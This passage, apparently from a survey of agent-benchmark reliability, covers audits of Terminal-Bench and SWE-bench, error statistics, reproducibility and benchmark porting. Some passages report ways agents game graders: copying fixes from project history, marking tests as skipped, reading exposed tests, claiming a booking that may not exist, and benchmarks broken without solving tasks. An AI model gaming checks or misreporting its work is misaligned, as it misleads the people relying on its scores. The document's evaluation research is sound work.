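*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

For the 19 agents, *ρ* was 0.958, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.881 to 0.979. By this formula, the squared changes in rank add up to about 48, as they would if twelve agents each moved two places and the others did not move. No agent moved more than three places.

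This is good evidence that the defects did not put weak agents ahead of much stronger ones. Anyone who used Terminal-Bench 2.0 to choose between agents 30 points apart would probably make the same choice today. But some correlation is to be expected, because 61 of the 89 tasks are the same in both versions. The repairs could have changed how the agents rank on the other 28 and still left the overall ranking fairly similar.

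A high correlation is also of little help in comparing agents with similar scores. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's own scaffold, gained over seven points more than the general trend and climbed three places, which matters to someone choosing among the leaders. The correlation is even less useful for judging absolute claims. If a company had decided to deploy an agent once it could do 70% of these tasks, a 12-point shift could easily change the decision.

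### How much one audit misses

In *Benchmarks as Software*, two strong coding agents, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, audited the tasks. They agreed well on the main defect in each task (kappa = 0.80), but they could still be wrong, since both could overlook the same fault.

The maintainers repaired 57.1% of the tasks that the workflow flagged (its precision), and the workflow had flagged 71.4% of the tasks on the final list of repairs (its recall). These percentages are consistent with 35 flagged tasks and 28 repaired tasks, with 20 tasks in both groups. The precision may be too low, because some of the flagged tasks that the maintainers left alone could have real defects. The recall probably overestimates the share of defects that the workflow finds, because the workflow helped to produce the list of repairs. A later section covers a separate check on tasks from other benchmarks,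 which avoids this circularity.

Another audit of the same tasks suggests that the maintainers left some defects in place. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) compared their AI auditor's findings with a draft of the Terminal-Bench repairs. The auditor found 14 of the 21 issues they identified in the draft, or 17 if partial matches count. It also reported major defects in seven tasks that the draft did not touch. The researchers checked 11 findings on these tasks by hand and fully confirmed eight, in six tasks. None of the six is among the 28 tasks repaired in Terminal-Bench 2.1. One has a speed requirement measured in microseconds, and another requires the agent to prepare images in a way that the instruction does not specify.

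Wang and colleagues also recalculated the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0 without the tasks that their auditor had flagged. The scores of the new top 15 entries rose by 6 to 15 points, and some entries moved seven places. These moves are larger than those in the 19-agent comparison, partly because entries near the top of a leaderboard have similar scores. However, dropping the hardest tasks would raise every score, and the auditor may have flagged some tasks partly because it had read the records of failed attempts at them. Wang and colleagues found that it also flagged many tasks that agents had passed, so failure was not the only reason it flagged tasks. Repairing a task avoids this problem and keeps the task in the benchmark.

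A simpler version of the auditor, which reads a task's files but no records of attempts, reported major defects in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, at roughly 60 cents per task. The share was highest, at 42%, for safety and alignment benchmarks, where complicated grading is common. In a hand check of 56 major findings, reviewers fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%, but none of the 12 benchmarks in the sample was a safety benchmark, so the check did not test the 42% figure.

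Audits do find many of the same defects when the defects are serious. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) lists 12 defects that an earlier audit found in ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of data-driven research, and that the benchmark's authors confirmed. They include tasks that nobody could solve and graders that rejected correct solutions. Wang and colleagues' auditor found 10 of the 12, but this comparison cannot reveal defects that both audits missed.

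### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified was itself the result of an audit. In 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three engineers on each problem, and OpenAI kept 500. The tests for those 500 still come from open-source projects. Developers wrote each test to check one particular change, so the tests may require details that only the original developers would know.

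OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, those that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

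This percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because models tend to fail problems with unfair tests, so selecting problems that a model fails turns up an unusually large share of flawed ones. At least 82 of the full 500 problems, or about 16%, are flawed. The true figure may be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for a change to Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. That name is not in the problem description, so a working solution that uses another name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the original developer had fixed three bugs at once and the tests check all three. Wang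 and colleagues' auditor flagged both the Pylint problem and the mathematics library problem as major defects without searching the web. Another 5.1% of the audited problems had other flaws.

Unfair tests can also favor models that remember the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. A model that had never seen the notes could write a sound solution to such a task and still score lower than one that had.

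OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited that benchmark too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. A researcher working with AI agents reviewed those in depth and judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Experienced engineers, five to a task, also reviewed them in depth and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

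The engineers agreed with 74% of the defect types that the agent-assisted review had assigned. This figure measures agreement on the kind of defect, not on whether a task was broken. The groups were not fully independent, because both started from the filter's selection and the engineers could consult its analysis after forming a first opinion. Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks in depth, so both percentages could be too low.

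OpenAI sorts the defects into four types:

- tests that demand details the instruction does not specify
- instructions that leave out requirements the tests enforce
- tests that check too little, so that incomplete solutions pass
- instructions that point to the wrong behaviour

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the instruction specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instruction exactly will fail.

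Models can also pass broken tasks. The best model passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, or about 587. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Tests that check too little could explain many of these passes, but that was the fault the engineers named most often for only about 69 tasks. In the other cases, the model may have guessed a hidden requirement, remembered the original fix or found a copy of it. The 80.3% score therefore contains errors in both directions, and it is hard to say which are larger.

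OpenAI also sells some of the models that these benchmarks score, which gives it an interest in which benchmarks people trust. In tests by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other benchmarks. However, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro in June because some models copied the solution from a project's history. This gives some independent support to OpenAI's decision to abandon the benchmark, but confirming OpenAI's count of broken tasks would require outsiders to review the same tasks.

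### Wrong solutions that pass

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from problems that a model failed, so it was suited to finding graders that reject correct solutions. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) started from solutions that had passed. They had a language model write extra tests for each problem and ran these on the reference solution and the agents' solutions. When the results differed, two of the researchers examined the case by hand.

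One problem involving Seaborn, a charting library, asks for a curve-fitting function that can handle missing data. The original test only covers points where both coordinates are missing, so the grader passed a solution from an IBM agent that stops with an error when just one coordinate is missing.

Yu and colleagues found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, despite the earlier review by 93 engineers. Of the 584 solutions that had passed the original tests for those problems, 92 were wrong. Another 79 wrong solutions came to light when they fixed the program that reads the test results, which had mishandled entries that ran over several lines. Allowing for overlap, they found 169 wrong solutions in SWE-bench Verified, and another 176 in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version. These are minimum figures, since the method only works on problems that at least one agent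 has passed and only catches mistakes that the new tests trigger.

The corrections changed the rank of 11 of the 45 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. This proportion appears to be the source of the 24% figure that Zhu and colleagues attribute to incomplete tests, although the fault in reading the results accounted for nearly half of the wrong solutions. At the top, an agent from Amazon had led another agent, devlo, by 55.0% to 54.2%. Seven of the Amazon agent's passes and three of devlo's were wrong, and the two now tie at 53.6%. An error rate of one or two per cent was enough to produce the lead because it differed between the agents.

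False passes can be far more extreme than this. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the Berkeley team got near-perfect scores on several agent benchmarks without solving any tasks.

### What an audit cannot find

All of these audits compare the parts of a task with one another. Auditors check whether the instruction matches the grader, whether the grader accepts correct solutions and rejects wrong ones, and whether the task can be completed in the environment. In their rubric, Wang and colleagues suggest imagining five competent developers who see only the instruction. If most of them would write a solution that the tests reject, the task has a defect.

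The task of writing a file that works as both C and Python now passes that test easily. The instruction is clear, the grader no longer penalizes leftover files, and 80% of attempts succeed. But few programmers will need such a file, and an agent that can write one may be poor at the maintenance and repair work that people do from a command line. An auditor could examine every part of this task and find nothing to report, because its files contain no description of the ability the score is supposed to represent. Similarly, an auditor can confirm that a solution to a SWE-bench problem fixes the bug without learning whether the project's maintainers would merge it.

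## Reproducing the scores

Even when a benchmark's tasks have passed an audit, an agent's score can change between runs, because the agent may repair a program in one run and fail to repair it in the next. Researchers look for this problem by trying to reproduce the score, but they use "reproducibility" for several different checks. For example, *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues, 2025) uses it for stable results "across versions, seeds, or environments". A score could easily be stable when only the seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) changes and still change a great deal in a new environment.

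### Four checks

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, separates most of these checks in its rules for awarding badges to published papers. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines a result as *repeatable* if researchers can reliably repeat their own computation, *reproducible* if an independent group can obtain it with the original researchers' code and data, and *replicable* if an independent group can obtain it with its own code and data. Papers from before 2020 may use the last two words the other way round, because ACM swapped them that year to match other sciences (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020).

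These definitions leave out recomputing a score from saved records, which is the cheapest check because nobody has to run an agent.

| Check | ACM's term | What a matching result rules out | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the score from saved records | None | Mistakes in adding up the results | The verdict on every task and the scoring rule |
| The same team reruns the same code | Repeatability | A score that came from one lucky run | The exact model version, the settings, the code commit (the identifier of one version of the code) and the container |
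| Another team reruns the same code | Reproducibility | Dependence on the first team's computers or on steps that nobody wrote down | The same items, in a form that outsiders can obtain |
| A team writes new code or new tasks | Replicability | A result peculiar to one program or one set of tasks | A specification detailed enough to build from |

Full records let anyone check the arithmetic, and also correct old scores after finding a fault in the grader. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that researchers publish each task's content, the test conditions, the model's response and the score. Its repository, OpenEval, already holds more than 10.7 million responses in one format. Shaw's comparison of two scoring rules depended on records of this kind.

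A team that reruns another team's code also reproduces any bugs in it. In the first version of its rules, ACM conceded that confirming a result with the original team's materials is weak confirmation, though an important first step. For example, a grader that scores attacks by tool name will make the same mistake wherever it runs. Writing a new grader from the specification might expose the mistake, and writing new tasks might reveal that the result depended on the old ones. Changing one at a time is better, because if both change and the scores disagree, nobody can tell which caused the difference. Later sections cover whether rankings hold on new test sets, and how evaluation frameworks and model providers affect scores.

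ACM's full definitions require the second team to obtain the measurement "with stated precision". Judging whether 70% and 73% are the same result requires knowing how precise they are.

### The precision of one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool of tasks that its designers could have chosen. If an agent passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, with one attempt at each, the standard error of its score is

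SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The standard error of a 70% score on 500 tasks is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 66% to 74%. On Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks, the interval for the same score would extend nearly 10 points either way.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but they often are not. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Coding benchmarks may have the same problem, since they tend to take many tasks from a few software projects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard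 errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

### Comparing two scores

Suppose one agent scores 70% and another 73%, each on 500 tasks. If the two results are treated as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or about 2.85 points. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives

*z* = 3 / 2.85 ≈ 1.05.

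By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if its *z* is at least 1.96. The 95% interval for this difference runs from about −2.6 to +8.6 points, so the data can't establish which agent is better, or that the two are equally good.

This calculation ignores the fact that both agents attempted the same tasks. A *paired* comparison looks at the tasks on which they disagreed. Let *b* be the number of tasks that only the higher-scoring agent passed, *c* the number that only the other agent passed, and *d* = (*b* − *c*)/*n* the difference in their scores. Then

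SE = √(((*b* + *c*)/*n* − *d*²) / *n*).

In each row of the table the scores are still 73% and 70%, but the agents disagree on a different number of tasks.

| Only the higher-scoring agent passed | Only the other agent passed | Standard error | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 95 | 2.9 points | 1.05 |
| 60 | 45 | 2.0 points | 1.47 |
| 30 | 15 | 1.3 points | 2.25 |

The first row is roughly what we would expect if the two agents' successes were independent, so pairing their results gains nothing. In the last row, the agents mostly pass and fail the same tasks, and the same three-point difference is significant. The difference becomes significant once the number of disagreements falls to about 59.

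Real agents are often closer to the middle row. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares large numbers of model pairs and finds, as a rule of thumb, that the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one score. For scores near 70% on 500 tasks, that is 2 points, so a lead of less than about 4 points is usually not significant. Anyone with the task-by-task results can calculate the exact figure, but a leaderboard that publishes only percentages does not provide them.

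### Noise between runs and noise from the choice of tasks

A score from one attempt per task depends on two kinds of luck. The agent might do better or worse if it tried the same tasks again, and the designers might have picked easier or harder tasks. Miller separates the two. Let *x* be the agent's long-run pass rate on a task, *σ*² the variance of its results between attempts at that task, and *K* the number of attempts at each task. The variance of the score is then

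(Var(*x*) + mean(*σ*²)/*K*) / *n*.

More attempts per task shrink only the second term. In one of Miller's examples, the pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the first term 1/12 and the second 1/6. On 500 tasks, the standard error would fall from 2.2 points with one attempt per task to 1.6 with four, but getting it below 1.3 would require more tasks. An analyst who counted four attempts at 500 tasks as 2,000 separate tasks would get 1.1 points, which is below the minimum possible with 500 tasks.

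*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much SWE-bench Verified scores vary between runs. The study ran 12 set-ups, each a model, a scaffold and a temperature setting, ten times on all 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, averaged 34.4% in one scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. By the standard-error formula, one run of this agent has a total standard error of 2.1 points. Since variances add, the choice of tasks must also contribute about 1.5 points. Reporting only the spread of the ten scores would therefore leave out about half of the variance.

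Wang criticizes the confidence intervals in the original Terminal-Bench paper for leaving out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. Leaving it out is legitimate only when the reader cares about no other tasks, as with a driving test whose questions are public.

Developers sometimes set a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero to remove the noise between runs. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, scores still varied at temperature zero, with a standard deviation as high as 1.8 points. Small differences in how computers round and group calculations can change a word early in a run, and the agent may then take a different approach to the whole task. A temperature of zero can also change the ability being tested. In another scaffold, DeepSWE-preview's average score fell from 31.4% at its usual temperature to 20.4% at zero.

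Repeated runs are most useful together with pairing. If two agents tend to fail the same tasks, pairing cancels much of the noise from the choice of tasks, leaving mostly the noise between runs, which repeated runs reduce. Wang compares two versions of a model that started from the same training checkpoint, again on SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired comparison could not separate them. Pairing gave a *z* of 1.7, and averaging each task's results over five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Two unrelated models would probably gain less, because they are less likely to fail the same tasks.

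### Replaying benchmarks that measure speed

In performance-optimization benchmarks, an agent has to make existing software run faster. The grader times the program, and the times vary with the machine. Chen, Sun and colleagues (*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, July 2026) tested whether the reference solutions of three such benchmarks were still valid when another team ran them. They ran all 740 solutions three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. The machines had the same memory and number of virtual processors, but the processors came from two makers and several generations.

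Each benchmark had its own rule for admitting a task. GSO, for example, generally required the reference solution to run at least 1.2 times as fast as the original code on every selected test. Chen and colleagues counted a task as valid only if its reference solution met the benchmark's rule in all 12 replays.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reference faster than the original code in all 12 replays | Reference met the benchmark's rule in all 12 replays | Median change in running time |
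|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 (89%) | 39 (38%) | −54% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 (34%) | 11 (8%) | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 (94%) | 411 (83%) | −56% |

SWE-Perf did worst even though its timings varied the least, with a typical standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points across the replays of a task. Its speed-ups are so small that a slight change in timing can erase them. (The −0.03% is not quite comparable with the other two medians, because SWE-Perf reports a cautious estimate of the gain that its timings support statistically.) Chen and colleagues suggest that one cause may be the benchmark's reliance on projects' existing unit tests, which developers did not write to put the faster code under load.

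GSO's 38% looks worse than it is, because in 52 of its tasks the reference solution was faster every time but missed the benchmark's rule at least once. Requiring success in all 12 replays is also strict. If a task had a 95% chance of meeting the rule each time, independently, it would pass all 12 replays only 54% of the time. ACM's database group, SIGMOD, asks reviewers of timing results to check that the conclusions match and does not expect identical numbers on different hardware. Most reference solutions in GSO and SWE-fficiency meet that standard, but most in SWE-Perf do not.

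Chen and colleagues did not replay the agents' solutions, so the study can't show how much the agents' scores or ranks would change on another machine. But it undermines claims that depend on an agent matching SWE-Perf's reference solutions, since on most tasks the reference is not reliably faster than the code it replaced.

The changes in rank that the study found came from recomputing scores from published results. SWE-fficiency divides each agent's speed-up by the reference's and takes a harmonic mean of these ratios, which gives heavy weight to the lowest ones. For the eight agents in this comparison, the ten worst of 498 tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight. When Chen and colleagues capped the penalty for a single task, six of the eight agents changed rank, and 8 of the 28 pairs of agents swapped order. Perfectly repeatable timings would not have removed this disagreement,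 because it depends on how much a developer thinks one very slow result should count.

### A check that repeats can still be wrong

*BenchMeUp* (October 2026) shows the same limit for pass/fail checks. All 198 of its tasks eventually passed the replay in a fresh container, but 18 failed at least one criterion when the researchers then compared them with their sources, the specification and their expected outcomes. In some of the 18, the test that was supposed to fail before the repair and pass afterwards did not do so.

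The researchers also inspected 40 tasks by hand and tried incorrect solutions on them. In six, the command that gives the overall verdict could give the wrong one. For example, an agent could mark the test to be skipped, and the command would accept the solution because no test had failed. Replaying that solution in more fresh containers would give the same wrong verdict.

Tasks can also stop replaying correctly over time. Seven of the 196 tasks in the finished package could not be used with existing repair tools and similar programs, in some cases because outside software had changed since the task was built. Saving an image of the whole container helps prevent this, since a list of packages to install is useless once someone removes one of them.

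### Reliability sets a ceiling on validity

Repeatable scores are still worth having, because a score that is mostly chance cannot predict anything well. Classical test theory, a framework from educational testing, makes this exact. It divides an observed score *X* into a stable part *T* and a random error *E*, and defines reliability *r* as the stable part's share of the variance across the agents being compared:

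*X* = *T* + *E*,  *r* = Var(*T*) / Var(*X*).

Suppose the benchmark is meant to predict some outside criterion *C*, such as how many of an agent's repairs a company's engineers accept. If the random error is unrelated to *C*, the covariance of *X* with *C* is the same as that of *T* with *C*. But *X* has a larger standard deviation than *T*, so the correlation shrinks:

corr(*X*, *C*) = corr(*T*, *C*) × √*r*.

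No correlation can exceed 1, so the benchmark's correlation with the criterion cannot exceed √*r*. With a reliability of 0.81, the correlation can be at most 0.90. It could also be zero, because the stable part of the scores may be unrelated to the criterion. For example, one grader in Terminal-Bench 2.0 penalized leftover files. If all of a benchmark's graders did this, the benchmark could rank agents very consistently by tidiness, which engineers might not care about at all.

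*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran each of 432 experimental set-ups five times. Among genuine attempts, about 54% of the variance in scores was noise between runs, so a single run has a reliability of roughly 0.46 and a ceiling of 0.68. Averaging five runs divides the noise variance by five, which raises the reliability to 0.46 / (0.46 + 0.54/5), or about 0.81.

Reliability also depends on which agents are compared. Suppose the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the agents' stable scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability is 100/104, or 0.96. If the comparison includes only leading agents, whose stable scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the reliability is 4/8, or 0.5, and the ceiling on the scores' correlation with another measure drops to 0.71. A developer who reports high reliability for a benchmark should therefore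 name the agents tested, because the figure may not apply to the comparisons among leading agents that readers care about.

The ceiling on the correlation assumes that errors in the score are unrelated to the criterion. If the same language model grades both the benchmark and the engineers' repairs, its mistakes may raise or lower both sets of grades together, and the correlation can exceed the ceiling without being evidence of anything useful.

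### When the agent itself is erratic

Low reliability can come from the agent rather than the benchmark. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software and restores the software to the same state before each run. On one task, the same model earned no points in one run and 68% of them in another. On an expense claim, a Qwen model scored 0.80 and later 0.10. If an agent really is this erratic, its scores should vary, and a benchmark that always gave the same score would hide variation that customers need to know about.

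This is a good objection to treating all variation as measurement error, but the score from one run is still a poor guide to the score from the next, whatever causes the variation. The average over many runs and tasks can be reliable even when the agent is inconsistent. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of a mid-range model on 32 test cases. The model passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and was inconsistent on the other 16. Yet its overall score, out of 100, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 between runs.

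Researchers also need evidence that the agent causes the variation. Restoring the software gives each run the same starting point, but a slow server or a failed tool call can still affect the run. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists these as possible causes, along with ambiguous instructions and time limits. Run records can help separate these causes, for instance if the low-scoring runs all contain a timeout.

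If the agent is the source of the variation, its consistency should be scored separately. Bjarnason and colleagues used their ten runs of DeepSWE-preview, in the scaffold where it averaged 34.4%, to estimate its results with five attempts at each task. They estimated that it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once and 15.5% all five times. The first figure is more relevant to a company that can recognise a good repair and discard the rest, and the second to one that has to use whatever the agent produces.

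## Running the benchmark through a standard interface

Evaluators often rerun a benchmark without its original code. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, came with a program for testing models. But according to Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks and collects their results, people now typically reimplement it in an evaluation framework that also runs many other benchmarks. The new version, or *port*, has the same questions but new code. Confirming a score with a port is therefore a stronger check than rerunning the original code, but a weaker one than writing new tasks.

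### What a framework fixes

Without a framework, someone has to connect each agent to each benchmark separately. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that each agent and each benchmark needs only one connection to Harbor, a framework that grew out of Terminal-Bench. In May 2026, Harbor supported 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks. This took about 100 connections, whereas connecting every pair separately would have taken at least 1,760.

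Each framework requires tasks in a fixed format. Harbor's consists of an instruction, an environment, a set of tests and a reference solution. The framework then calls the model, with default settings for options such as temperature. Inspect, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, can call models from many providers through one interface. It has a companion collection of ported benchmarks called Inspect Evals. A framework for agents also supplies the tools, runs the grader when the agent stops and saves a record of the run.

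The record of a run determines which later checks are possible. Epoch AI stores the prompt, response and score for every question and displays them in Inspect's log viewer, so outsiders can look for grading mistakes. An agent's record should also include the final state of the environment. In Anthropic's example, an agent announces that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Records in a common format also make large comparisons easier. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, another framework, used 21,730 runs to separate the effects of the model, the scaffold and the benchmark.

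### Porting SWE-Lancer to Harbor

SWE-Lancer's 463 freelance jobs all involve one company's software. In 198 of them the agent has to fix a problem, and in the other 265 it acts as a manager and picks the correct proposal from several. Porting the benchmark to Harbor took five steps.

1. The developers rewrote the instructions for an agent that works from the command line, because the original prompt was for one that could only run Python.
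2. They reused the original container images, with a few additions.
3. They attached the original tests and kept nearly all of the grading logic.
4. They ran the reference solutions, which all passed.
5. They compared the port with the original. For this they added Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to the original software, so that the same agent could attempt all 463 tasks on both sides.

Every port to Harbor then goes through three reviews. An automated reviewer checks the format, the documentation and whether the reference solutions have passed. One to three trained reviewers check the environment and the comparison with the original benchmark. Finally, the team lead approves any difficult decisions, such as running the comparison on only a sample of the tasks. A port that fails a review goes back to its contributor. Harbor's format changes over time, so a separate team periodically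 updates the older ports.

The SWE-Lancer port may let agents read the tests, and these checks would probably not expose this. Agents can call a tool that tries out the software as a user would. Harbor cannot run this tool outside the agent's reach, so the port runs it in the agent's own part of the container, with the tests unzipped. In the original, the tests are in a password-protected archive, and agents could already replace them without the password, but they could not read them as easily. The reference solutions would pass even if the tests were readable, and a comparison between the port and the original would also pass if the agent used for it never read the tests.

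### Setting a tolerance for the parity check

A *parity check* compares a port with its original. Shi and colleagues use the same agent, model, tools, prompt and settings for both and normally run each three times. A port passes if the two average scores agree within a margin consistent with their standard errors.

This rule has a weakness: noisier scores have larger standard errors, so a port is more likely to pass when the comparison is less informative. A stricter approach is to decide beforehand how large a difference would be acceptable, and pass the port only if the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that tolerance. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of *σ* between runs, and each side runs *k* times. The 95% interval then extends

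1.96 × *σ* × √(2/*k*)

either way. The choice of tasks adds no noise, because both sides attempt the same ones.

For one agent on SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues measured a *σ* of 1.5 points. Suppose that a port of this benchmark scores one point below the original and the tolerance is three points. With three runs of each version, the interval for the difference is −3.4 to +1.4, so the check is inconclusive. With five runs of each, it is −2.9 to +0.9, and the port passes. In practice, estimating *σ* from so few runs would widen both intervals. The tolerance should depend on how people will use the port. Three points is too wide for comparing a new agent's score on the port with a rival's published score two points away.

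Shi and colleagues describe completed parity checks for dozens of ports. How much evidence they provide varies a great deal.

| Benchmark | Tasks compared | How the check worked |
|---|---|---|
| DA-Code (data science) | All 479 in the port | Three runs found no statistically significant difference. |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | All 225 | One check compared the original with an older port, and another compared the older port with Harbor's. |
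| GAIA2 (using simulated apps) | 100 of 800 | The benchmark's own agent ran twice on each side. |
| CyberGym (triggering security flaws) | 10 of 1,507 | The same agent ran on both sides. The full benchmark needs about 10 terabytes of container images. |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | None | The original has no software for running agents, so the developers checked only that agents' scores on the port looked plausible. |

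Small differences can add up across two stages of checking, so if each stage allows a difference of three points, the total could be six. A small sample can also miss every broken task. If a port broke 5% of its tasks at random, a sample of ten would contain no broken tasks about 60% of the time.

GAIA2 had a larger sample, and its reference solutions passed on all 800 tasks. But people who later reviewed four of the tasks found that the port never triggered the simulated events the grader was waiting for, so every attempt timed out, whatever the agent did. The parity check may have missed this because GAIA2's own agent uses the simulated apps directly, while the agents that Harbor normally runs reach them through a separate service. A parity check should therefore include at least one agent of the kind that people will run on the port.

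### Faults that a faithful port preserves

If the port copies the original grader exactly, the false-fail rate *f* and the false-pass rate *g* are the same on both sides. By the earlier formula for grader errors, the difference between the two scores is then

*s*₁ − *s*₂ = (1 − *f* − *g*)(*p*₁ − *p*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates. Errors in the grader make the two versions look more alike. If *f* and *g* add up to 0.4, a real difference of five points shows up as three. A grader that passes every attempt would give perfect parity.

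OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-bench Pro to be broken. The benchmark has a port in Harbor, and when Shi and colleagues ran its reference solutions, 15 were invalid and another 9 timed out. They also describe a task whose tests require specific labels and log messages that are not in the instruction. A correct solution will fail that task in both the original and the port, so the parity check will not detect the flaw.

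DA-Code's scoring program needed eleven corrections before the benchmark's own reference answers received full marks. Developers can repair such faults when they port a benchmark, but the port's scores may then no longer be comparable with published ones. To address this, they can first check that the unrepaired port reproduces the original benchmark's scores, then release the repaired port under a new version number.

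An audit of ported tasks found faults in the originals as well as faults that the ports had introduced. While Shi and colleagues were selecting hard tasks from their ports for a new benchmark, Harbor-Index, *Benchmarks as Software* audited a random 34 of the 80 tasks in a draft, using the same workflow as on Terminal-Bench. The Harbor team reviewed all 34 by hand, including those that the workflow had not flagged, which avoids the circularity of the check on Terminal-Bench.

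The workflow flagged 14 tasks, and the reviewers confirmed that 12 were defective. They also found at least three defective tasks that the workflow had missed, including one with a wrong reference answer and one with two plausible answers. The workflow therefore caught at most 80% of the defective tasks in this sample. At least 15 of the 34 tasks had defects, but that share is a poor estimate for ports in general, because the draft consisted of tasks that agents tend to fail. The Harbor team then repaired or dropped tasks before release.

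Two bugs in shared grading code affected thirteen tasks. The grader for GSO, the speed benchmark, ran the agent's program twice, and the one for GAIA2 mishandled special characters. A mistake in shared code affects many tasks, but a single fix can correct them all.

### Settings that still change the score

Two models can run in the same framework and still face different conditions, because frameworks leave many settings open and have different defaults. Epoch AI found such differences even for GPQA Diamond. The lm-evaluation-harness, a framework from the research group EleutherAI, includes an instruction to think step by step and defaults to a temperature of 0 for models accessed through a provider. OpenAI's software for its gpt-oss models includes no such instruction and uses a temperature of 1. When Epoch AI tried various prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, the average score ranged from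 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, these differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single version varied by about as much. The result is weak evidence that prompts matter much for recent models on simple tests.

Scaffolds matter more. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alters GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The typical effect is probably smaller. Across 54 benchmarks, Shi and colleagues estimate a range of about 9 points between four scaffolds, compared with 45 between eight models. But such an average can hide large effects for particular models.

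Part of the scaffold's effect on scores comes from time limits. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, than in Terminus-2, a simple scaffold from Terminal-Bench's developers. When *Benchmarks as Software* extended the time limits to as much as 32 times the original, most of the gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. So the models could do most of the same tasks in Terminus-2, but more slowly. The slower speed will matter to a developer who waits for each answer, but may not matter to one who leaves an agent running overnight.

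Longer time limits did not help every agent equally. Small Qwen models gained from them but still solved fewer tasks than stronger models, and they timed out on some tasks even at the longest limits. The experiment covered only some of the agents because of its cost. Time also does not explain every scaffold effect. On Harbor-Index, GPT-5.5 passed 28.0% of the tasks in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2, which had more timeouts but also lacks built-in tools for images and the web.

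Memory limits raise a similar problem. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports running one Claude model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six sets of memory and processor limits. Under the strictest, the system stopped any container that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, even briefly, and 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure problems. Tripling the limits cut these failures to 2.1% but barely changed the score, because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway.

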